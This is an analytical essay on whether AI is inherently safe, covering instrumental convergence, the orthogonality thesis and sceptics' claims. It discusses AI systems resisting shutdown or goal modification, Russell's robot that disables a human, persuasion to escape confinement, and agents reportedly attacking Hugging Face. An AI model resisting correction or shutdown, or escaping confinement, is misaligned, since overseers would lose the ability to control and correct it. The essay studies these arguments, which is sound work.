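# Arguments that AI is inherently safe and need not be contained, and the objections to them

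## What it means to call AI inherently safe

Some researchers, executives and philosophers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is inherently safe. They mean that an AI system is not dangerous by nature, and that any harm it does must come from bad design, bad use or bad surroundings. Many of them conclude that nobody needs to contain capable AI. Their opponents think that a sufficiently capable system could do serious damage without anyone intending it, and some fear human extinction. Both camps include people who build the technology. The disagreement is older than today's language models, and in 2026 it reached television interviews and presidential posts.

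Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling the danger, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) add that such a system would also cope with unfamiliar domains, unlike "narrow" AI built for a single field such as chess. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Neither definition mentions feelings, consciousness or motives. An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal, such as running code or using websites. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "catastrophic" for serious damage to human well-being worldwide with ten million or more deaths, and "existential" for a threat of human extinction.

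Containing an AI system can mean restricting what it can reach, such as networks, tools and people, or restricting who can reach it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, calls the first kind confinement and defines it as placing a system within a restricted environment. A common example is the sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. An example of the second kind is keeping a model's trained parameters on the developer's own servers. An argument against one kind of restriction may not apply to the other. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover project human nature onto machines, warned against keeping AI research "under lock and key", 21st Century Chronicle reported. He was objecting to secrecy about research, and a person can share that objection while running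 every untested agent in a sandbox.

### Four claims that people run together

The strongest version of the claim that AI is inherently safe is that no AI could be dangerous. If that were true, containment would have no purpose. A single counterexample would disprove it, and Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, offers the case of a person who sets out to build a malevolent system. He argues that safety researchers might prevent every accident and still have no defense against someone who builds a dangerous machine on purpose. This counterexample succeeds if the builder has the skill to make something capable. It is much weaker against more modest claims, because a saboteur's ability to build a dangerous machine is no evidence that a careful company will build one by mistake.

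A more modest claim is that AI as developers normally build it is not dangerous. Some people hold this because they think machines have no drives of their own, others because they think training produces obedience. Containment would then be unnecessary for any system that turned out as its makers intended. But somebody has to check that it did, and a restricted environment is the sensible place to do that. Normal practice also keeps changing, so the claim could be true of a program that answers questions and false of an agent that works unsupervised on a network for hours.

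Other people say that AI is dangerous only if someone makes it so. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writes that he worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. If a system never acts on its own initiative, its owner has less reason to seal it off from the internet. But if the danger lies in the user, the obvious response is to restrict who can use a capable system and for what. Anyone who places the danger in people and also wants developers to publish their models freely needs a further premise, such as that a published model adds little to the harm people could already do.

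A final view is that AI's dangers are ordinary ones, which ordinary engineering handles. But ordinary engineering includes containment, since programmers routinely isolate software they do not yet trust and limit its permissions. Someone who takes this view therefore still has to weigh how much isolation a given system warrants against the drawbacks, and some systems will warrant a lot. The view also depends on the engineering being done in time. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) grants some truth to the idea that safety will "take care of itself", because firms will pay for it once they use AI in critical work. It then objects that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology advances, and that safety research also takes time.

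Of the four claims, only the claim that no AI could be dangerous would make both kinds of containment unnecessary everywhere, and it is the hardest to defend. Much confusion arises when people establish one of the weaker claims and then draw the conclusion that only the strongest would support.

### What serious harm requires

An AI system can do serious harm only if four conditions hold together. The system must be capable of the harm. Either the system or a person using it must have a harmful aim. The system must have access to the world through networks, machinery or people who act on its output. Finally, the defences against it must fail. People who argue that AI is inherently safe claim that at least one of these conditions does not hold, or never will.

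"Harmful aim" has to be read broadly here. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a powerful system could do harm without hating anybody, because indifference to human survival could be enough. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock-market fall to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of machines doing harm before a supervisor could react. That harm came from software pursuing an ordinary commercial aim. Malfunctions fit the scheme less well, because an automatic defence system that kills someone through a fault is hardly pursuing an aim at all. The comparison with ordinary engineering is most convincing in such cases.

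*Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for how developers could justify the safety of a particular system, makes a similar division using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is unable to steal it, because guards and locks would stop him, or because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. The owner may also hire a security firm and accept its manager's word that the diamond is safe. Similarly, a developer can try to show that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that restrictions and monitoring would prevent one, or that the system reliably acts in accordance with human interests. These arguments correspond to capability, to access and defences, and to aim. The manager's word corresponds to the testimony of a trustworthy AI adviser. The same conditions still apply, but the adviser judges whether they are met. A safety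 case of this kind needs evidence about one system in one setting, whereas the claim that AI is inherently safe covers every system, including those not yet built, and so needs a much stronger argument.

Because all the conditions must hold at once, the chance of harm by a given route is a product:

P(harm) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(W | C, A) × P(F | C, A, W)

Here C stands for capability, A for a harmful aim, W for access to the world and F for failed defences, and each bar means "given that". Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, relied on this structure when he objected that doomsday scenarios need a long series of contingencies, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse" (quoted by Yampolskiy).

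Shermer is right about any single chain of events. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has a one-in-two chance of holding and that none affects the others. The chance of all four holding is then one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. But the conditions do affect one another. Owners give a more capable system more to do, and therefore more access, and such a system is also better at finding gaps in a defence. If capability guaranteed the other three conditions, the chance would be one in two. There are also many routes to a dangerous system, as Yampolskiy stresses, from errors in design or data to deliberate misuse, and blocking one leaves the rest open. However many scenarios critics of the safety arguments describe, though, each must still meet all the conditions, and a longer list is not by itself evidence of a high total probability.

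### How researchers have classified the sceptics

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, had a panel of experts consider worries about losing control of computer-based intelligences. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, the panel reported that it was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". It doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of control. But it also reviewed work on principles for guiding the behaviour of autonomous systems, so its members still thought that machine behaviour needed attention.

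Six years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey labelled the sceptical position "Little risk, no action needed". A person can accept the first half of that label without the second. At the survey's threshold for catastrophe of ten million deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, so someone who believed the risk was that small could still favour modest precautions. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed confinement among the more promising measures for the medium term.

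Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, collected similar objections and sorted the reactions of technical audiences. Some listeners deny that there is a problem. Some accept it but argue against working on it, saying it is insoluble or that other things matter more. Others propose an instant solution. Yampolskiy, who draws on Russell's list, reports that it includes "Can't we just put it in a box?" among the flawed suggestions. Russell takes the danger seriously but does not regard containment as an easy remedy. One reason for doubt comes from role-playing trials, recounted in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, in which a man playing the confined AI often persuaded his gatekeepers, by argument alone, to let him out. People who say that AI need not be contained therefore face opposition both from those who would contain it and from those who doubt that containment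 would work.

Yampolskiy's 2021 taxonomy is the fullest of these lists. It sorts the objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Several entries correspond to the conditions for harm.

| Condition that proponents deny | Examples from Yampolskiy's list |
|---|---|
| Capability | Superintelligence is impossible; AI cannot generate novel plans |
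| Harmful aim | Drives for self-preservation and control do not just appear; superintelligence is benevolence; AI can be just a tool |
| Access to the world | AI has no body and so cannot hurt us |
| Failure of defences | We can always turn it off; regulation will prevent problems |

Other entries don't deny any of the conditions. Someone who says that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, or that something else matters more, is talking about where to spend money and attention. They may well believe that AI will be dangerous when it comes.

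Yampolskiy argues against the views he classifies. He wants to reduce scepticism about AI risk, compares it with climate change denial, and calls those who reject any concern at all "AI Risk Deniers". His example of this extreme group is the AAAI panel, which fits poorly. In the passage he quotes, the panel doubts that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control will happen, but does not dismiss every concern about existing systems. In a later and longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguish denialism, which dismisses the dangers, from scepticism, which accepts some risk but doubts its extent. They then sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presumes that the objections are mistaken. Both surveys are useful catalogues of the arguments, but neither is neutral. Yampolskiy also records sceptics calling safety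 researchers "crazy" and "fearmongers". Calling the two sides "proponents" and "critics" of the safety arguments leaves open which side is right.

### Who holds such views in late 2026

The best-known recent statement comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a September 2026 interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He said of 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." He called other AI leaders' warnings irresponsible and said those leaders must have ulterior motives. According to Financial Express, he suggested that some companies calling for a slowdown want relief from legal liability. Nvidia's sales depend on continued growth in AI, so critics can question his motives just as easily, and questioning motives doesn't establish whether the warnings are true.

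Taken literally, Huang's figure covers only the end of the world by a particular date, and leaves open whether AI can do lesser but still serious harm. In his other remarks, he treats AI's dangers as ordinary and manageable. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, reports that Huang compares AI with cars, which became safer as they developed, and that he calls safety "paramount". Whiteside, in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, adds that Huang would rely on existing law until a clear gap appears.

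Huang's company, Nvidia, sells containment tools and in late September released a safety platform for AI agents. One part, OpenShell, puts agents in isolated environments and limits the files, tools, networks and credentials they can reach. Another, Sentry, runs outside the agent's software boundary and can, by Nvidia's account, quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross that boundary. An Nvidia vice president said, as Hong reports, that the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. The platform does show that the head of a company can put the chance of doom by 2030 at zero and still regard confining agents as normal good practice. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December, Huang supported access to both open and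 closed models provided they are evaluated and have security safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*.

President Donald Trump came closer to claiming that no AI could be dangerous. In a September post that Hong quotes, he called the idea of AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" a hoax, but gave no argument. In February 2025, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-teaching company Coursera, had denied that AI is "inherently unsafe" in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack a set of engineering problems. By late November, enough executives were saying that AI should be "just a tool" that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, complained that some of them do nothing different in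 their products, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

The different claims mix easily, as they do in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, published on 27 November by the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026). Gyges maintains that AI does pretty much what people tell it to, that failures usually come from bad instructions, and that the remedy is the kind of human supervision that airlines, banks and power plants already have. The first claim is about AI as developers normally build it, the second blames people, and the third treats the risk as ordinary. Gyges also argues that people can unplug any present system because it needs electricity, hardware and constant upkeep from humans, but accepts that an AI able to obtain its own power, parts and guarded warehouse would be some cause for worry. On that reasoning, today's systems are safe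 because of what they cannot yet do, and anyone calling them safe would need a new argument if that changed.

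## The argument that machines have no drive to harm or to survive

A more ambitious argument than Gyges's is meant to apply however capable AI becomes. People and animals attack rivals and cling to life because they evolved to do so. Machines did not evolve, so according to this argument they have no motive to attack anyone or to protect themselves. If that is right, an AI system can have a harmful aim only if a person gives it one.

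### The steps of the argument

Authors stress different parts of the argument, but in full it has five steps:

1. Animals, including humans, seek dominance and protect their own lives because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so.
2. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Apart from natural selection, such drives come only from deliberate design.
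5. An AI system therefore has them only if someone builds them in.

Whitby and Oliver (2000) gave an early version of this argument in *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*. They were answering Kevin Warwick and other writers who had predicted that intelligent machines would come to rule people. They accepted that a takeover was logically possible. But Warwick had treated superior intelligence as enough to gain power, and they pointed out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies. They also argued that almost everyone who wrote about a takeover had left out motivation. Gaining power over humans would take robots a great deal of effort, and Whitby and Oliver saw no reason for them to make it. They suspected that people were projecting human motives onto machines. A malevolent programmer might install a wish to dominate, but they regarded human malevolence as a familiar and separate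 problem.

The psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes being smart from wanting something. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he compares the fear of conquering robots to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize cattle. He argues that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because a competitive process produced both. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

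LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador spelled out the evolutionary step in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American. They call intelligence an adaptation, like horns or claws, that can help an animal dominate but does not make it want to. They cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live largely alone. Male elephants do fight for dominance, but over access to females, and LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

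The animal evidence supports the claim about aggression much better than the claim about survival. Elephants and orangutans differ in how much they fight, but both avoid death. LeCun and Zador can correctly reply that both evolved, but then their behavior cannot show what an intelligent system that did not evolve would do.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Evolution may well produce a survival instinct, but that does not mean nothing else can produce similar behaviour. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, identified this gap in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, though he also credited the article with a good question: since people choose an AI's objective, why must that objective reward seeking power? Some defenders of the no-drive argument state the fourth step more cautiously. A contributor to a discussion in Human Progress, a newsletter, wrote that a drone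 has no motive to preserve itself "unless we deliberately build or evolve it". The words "evolve it" matter because developers adjust a modern AI system's behaviour over many rounds of training and keep what scores well, rather than writing it line by line.

### Survival as a means to other goals

The main reply is that a system may protect itself without a survival instinct, because most goals are easier to achieve if the system keeps running. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

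Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out an early version of the objection. He argues that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its designers need not give it a desire for power, because being turned off would stop it from winning games and more computing power would help it win more. He also expects advanced systems to improve themselves and to protect their goals from modification. He defines these "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

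The reasoning comes from economics. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that others can exploit an agent that breaks certain rules of consistent choice. An advanced system that understood this would have reason to make its behaviour more consistent, and so to pursue whatever helps it achieve its goals, including staying in operation.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the argument more carefully. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often make success more likely if it is still around later. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word for this reason to survive. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we don't usually say they have a drive to do so.

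Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping the same goals is even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. A change of goal is a greater threat, because the future agent would then work towards something else. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a new goal to make its promises credible to others.

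Like LeCun, Zador and Pinker, Bostrom warns against reading human passions into machines and separates intelligence from final goals. But they infer that a machine without a survival instinct will not defend itself, while he holds that planning for almost any lasting goal could lead to self-defence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, blurs the distinction between a survival instinct and self-defence as a means to a goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), written by a sceptical journalist, reports his remark about AI systems that "They want to survive like we do". He was describing a test in which researchers had told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and then let it learn that it would be shut down. Asked whether the chatbot has a survival instinct, Hinton instead gave an argument about subgoals. Such an argument does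 not require an instinct like ours, and in this test the researchers had supplied the overriding goal.

### The 2019 debate

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, shared the Scientific American article on Facebook in September 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, began with the case of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He wrote that it would resist shutdown because shutdown would end its earnings.

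Russell then offered a tiny mathematical model. It was a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that would disable the human. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off. If the robot is otherwise certain to succeed, its expected rewards are:

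Leave the human alone: 1 − p

Press the button: 1

Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero. The robot is rewarded only for coffee and has no hatred, fear or wish to live. Russell's example disproves the claim that self-protective behaviour needs a built-in survival drive.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five replies. He argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. He said that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that competent ones would also include a way to add new safeguards later. In his view, even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. He also argued that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar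 computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun's remark about safeguards holds in Russell's model. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, the robot can expect 1 − c from pressing it, so pressing is better only if c is smaller than p, the chance of shutdown. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown and a penalty of 0.5, the robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 0.5 if it presses the button. LeCun compared leaving out such a penalty to building a car without brakes.

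A penalty covers only what its designers thought of. Zador, who took LeCun's side, unintentionally gave an example. He objected that killing people was hardly the robot's best solution, since they might retaliate or build protector robots, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that disabling the human *was* the best solution in the model he had defined, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he hoped to avoid. The forcefield injures no one, so a penalty for injuring people would not prevent it.

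Zador then clarified his objection by comparing the killer robot to X = 642 and Y = −638 as a solution to X + Y = 4, which is valid but, he thought, not natural. This is a reasonable complaint about probability. Russell had shown that an ordinary goal can lead to a dangerous plan, but one constructed example cannot show how often that happens.

Francesca Rossi, another participant, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Russell replied that people do so all the time, and cited social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the case unremarkable, because the company had noticed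 the problem and corrected it. The case is evidence that capable designers choose bad objectives and that they can replace them, at least when the software has no means of resisting the change.

LeCun also argued that machines should be easier to govern than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas societies can shape human behaviour only from outside, through education and law. This is a real advantage, but Bostrom's argument about preserving goals implies that a capable agent would have reason to avoid a modification that made its current goal harder to achieve. Bengio likewise thought that systems might one day foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun proposed that equally powerful AI systems could set them, and Bengio answered that the learned judges already used in AI training tend to be biased.

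A year before LeCun, Pinker reached a similar conclusion. He called stories about a disastrously literal AI self-refuting because they assume that designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would foolishly give it control without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would fail to understand what people meant. His remark about designers raises the same issue as LeCun's remark about brakes. But his point about the machine conflicts with his own distinction between thinking and wanting. A system could understand what its designers meant and still pursue something else, because understanding an intention does not create a motive to carry it out.

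By the end, the participants had narrowed their disagreement. LeCun accepted that designers cannot predict every consequence of a fixed objective and must be able to update it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that had a bad, unchangeable objective and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He worried that as agents became more powerful, their mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react.

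One of LeCun's replies is out of date. In 2019 he wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance, which then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were choosing their own steps in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In his review, Turner complained that the debate lacked a clear question. In his view, the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy in a particular environment, given a view of which goals the agent might have. For systems that learn, they should have asked how likely training is to produce power-seeking behaviour.

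Turner and colleagues addressed the first of these questions in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They too used Markov decision processes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible in the environment. They defined power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. They then compared two actions, one of which leaves more final outcomes reachable, including a counterpart for every outcome reachable after the other. For most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the optimal policy chooses the action that leaves more outcomes reachable.

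A small case shows why. An agent can accept shutdown, or it can stay on and then choose freely among outcomes A, B and C. Suppose that nobody knows its goal, so each of the four outcomes gets a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. No outcome has an advantage, and each is therefore equally likely to have the highest value:

P(shutdown is best) = 1/4

P(staying on is best) = 3/4

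With n alternatives to shutdown, the chance that shutdown is best falls to 1/(n + 1). For 99 alternatives it is 1 per cent.

The same count works without probabilities. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues count this way, by shuffling rewards among outcomes, so their result does not depend on one exact distribution of goals.

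This calculation makes instrumental convergence precise and answers part of Zador's complaint, because staying on turns out to be best for most goals. But the example involves little danger, since the agent gives up nothing by staying on and no human objects or stands in the way. The figure of three in four also combines A, B and C. If A means disabling the humans, B means playing chess and C means calculating digits of pi, then A is best for only one goal in four, the same as shutdown.

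### Trained goals and the critics of the theorem

Developers do not pick goals at random. Suppose the values in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training adds 0.5 to the value of shutdown. Shutdown is then best about 73 per cent of the time instead of 25. Even with 99 alternatives, it is best about 51 per cent of the time. Training could also lower the value of shutdown, for example if a company rewards an agent for finishing long projects, which shutdown would prevent. The result therefore depends on how training changes the agent's goals, and nobody can find that out by counting possible goals.

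The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and real systems are not optimal. A trained system may never find a strategy that would earn more reward, or it may repeat behavior that worked in training, whether or not it still earns reward. Experiments on trained models are therefore better evidence about real systems than the theorem.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow sets these doubts aside and asks how much would follow if goals really were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He separates two claims that people often merge: that resources, technology or survival would be useful to Sia if she had them, and that it would be rational for her to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he does not try to become one because he thinks the money is not worth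 the effort. Similarly, if Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, a detour to gather resources would delay the delivery.

Gallow then proves that if Sia's desires are random, any two actions are equally likely to be the better one. This holds in the small case, where shutdown beats each of A, B and C half the time, though it rarely beats all three at once.

He does find three biases. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that give her more choices later, and, in many decisions, actions that preserve her desires. In a simple example of the third bias, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will lead her to take the first prize. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two outcomes instead of being led to a single one. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from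 the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three.

But a bias towards later choices can make Sia more likely to risk death. Gallow imagines a game in which she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so under his assumptions a randomly motivated Sia will probably play. He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, yet any given person will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

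David Thorstad, another philosopher, is similarly sceptical. *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* argues that the leading theorems do not establish that AI agents are likely to seek power in a way that disempowers humanity. For example, an agent that stays switched on to play chess keeps its options open without taking anything from anyone.

Another criticism concerns goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a necessary means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be correct about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about behaviour. An agent that uses its current goal to compare plans will usually rank a plan that keeps the goal above one that abandons it.

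Defenders of instrumental convergence can also answer Gallow. In his model, Sia can care strongly about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so she might dislike gathering resources as much as she likes what they would get her. But if developers train an agent mainly on results, its goals will mostly concern results, and resources will be useful to it more often than to an agent with random desires. Gallow anticipates a similar objection, that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little sacrifice. He replies that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so the objection assumes something about its desires. The objection does need that assumption, but training can justify it, and Gallow himself finds it reasonable to think that an agent trained for a task will tend to want to do it. He recommends more empirical work on what desires AI systems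 are likely to have, if any.

### Whether a misaligned AI would bother with people

Some people grant that an AI might end up with aims nobody intended and still think it would leave humans alone. They point out that species and groups with conflicting interests rarely exterminate one another. Humans could wipe out most of the world's bees, but bees pollinate crops, so people protect them. In other cases, avoiding a rival is easier than fighting it, or the stronger party ignores the weaker one. A more capable AI would be better at destroying people, but also better at trading with them, keeping out of their way or finding resources elsewhere, so no one can predict from capability alone which it would choose.

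Zador's point about retaliation supports this view, since attacking humans is risky for any machine that humans can hurt. Gallow adds that humans might threaten some of a superintelligence's aims but help with others. These points count against the idea that conflict is inevitable.

Retaliation, mutual benefit and indifference are weaker as grounds for confidence. Retaliation deters only while humans can do serious damage, and mutual benefit lasts only while humans offer something that a machine cannot get more easily elsewhere. Indifference is the least comforting of the three, because people have destroyed many rainforest species without any hostility, by clearing land for other uses. Examples of peaceful coexistence in nature are also hard to apply to AI, because most involve creatures whose needs barely overlap, whereas an AI might depend on the same electricity and land as people. It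 might also keep humans alive but under its control, much as people keep farm animals, and many would regard that as a disaster in itself.

### What the no-drive argument still supports

The no-drive argument refutes any prediction that machines will seek conquest simply because they are intelligent. Greater intelligence does not by itself make a machine hostile, and the behaviour of ambitious primates is poor evidence of how a machine will behave. Omohundro and Bostrom do not rely on that prediction, but popular accounts of robot uprisings often do. Anyone who expects an AI system to resist its owners has to explain what it is trying to achieve, why staying switched on would help, and why the benefits of resisting would outweigh the drawbacks.

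A program that answers one question and stops has almost nothing to gain from running longer, as LeCun said of the robot that has delivered its coffee. This argument for safety weakens as tasks grow longer and more open-ended. An agent that manages investments for years never reaches a point where its task is finished, so its safety depends on whether its objective gives enough weight to human control.

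LeCun's defence of AI therefore relies on safeguards as well as on missing instincts, and he and Omohundro disagree mainly about how hard those safeguards are to get right. Whitby and Oliver also recommended precautions despite the absence of a motive. They called a takeover improbable but warned against complacency, and wanted failsafe mechanisms and humans as the final judges of decisions. In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, the part of their paper on precautions, they treat the problem as crime prevention, in which people try to remove motive, means and opportunity together because no single safeguard is infallible.

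## The argument that greater intelligence brings better values

Another argument for safety is that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also understand right and wrong far better, and would act on that understanding. Nobody can consistently use both this argument and the no-drive argument, which depends on the premise that intelligence does not supply any goals, including good ones.

The dispute is much older than AI. Kant held that greater rationality brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied this, as the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021).

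### The four premises

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Whoever grasps a moral truth has a motive to act on it.
4. Those truths protect humans.

If all four are true, it seems that a superintelligence would protect humans without anyone having to train or confine it. But the conclusion depends on all four. If there are no moral truths, a superintelligence has none to discover. If they exist but intelligence does not reveal them, a machine could excel at engineering and know nothing about ethics. It could also know that an act was wrong and do it anyway, as people often do. And if the moral truths do not favour humans, a perfectly moral machine might still get rid of us.

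The argument requires a strong premise about motivation, because the machine is safe only if its moral motive outweighs its other desires every time the stakes are high. A person can sincerely believe she ought to do something, feel some pull towards doing it, and still do something else because another desire is stronger. Bostrom points out that an agent might have other standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs.

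Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, discusses the first three premises in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He calls their combination, with the motive strong enough to compel action, the "Moral Realism Tall Order", after moral realism, the view that there are moral truths. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they hold together, but he does not rule it out, and he recommends giving the combination a probability. Let q be that probability, r the risk of catastrophe if the combination is false, and s the risk if it is true. Then:

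P(catastrophe) = (1 − q) × r + q × s

Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it. Then q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If r is 20 per cent and s is 5 per cent, the overall risk is about 12 per cent. So a person who thinks the Tall Order is more likely true than false should worry less, but still has good reason to take precautions.

The argument depends on its fourth premise, that moral truths protect humans, and several writers who take moral truth seriously doubt it. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). If the true morality says only to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence should turn all the matter it can into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would devote almost the whole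 accessible universe to pleasure but keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a godlike ability to see things from other beings' points of view. He doubts that a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth at all.

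A morality of rules would be less drastic, but it might do little for people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that AIs with a moral duty not to lie to people or kill them would not necessarily care whether people flourished. Müller and Cannon even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate it, and they add that calling it a "risk" would then be odd. That may be so, but people who ask whether AI is safe usually want to know whether they and their children will survive it, and a moral argument for replacing them would not reassure them.

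### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply to the whole argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in the same 2012 paper as his account of instrumental convergence. The thesis says that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi.

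The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions that have nothing to do with ethics. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, because it would lack the memory. A highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, he can defend the thesis without denying that there are moral truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty reveals moral truths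 and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

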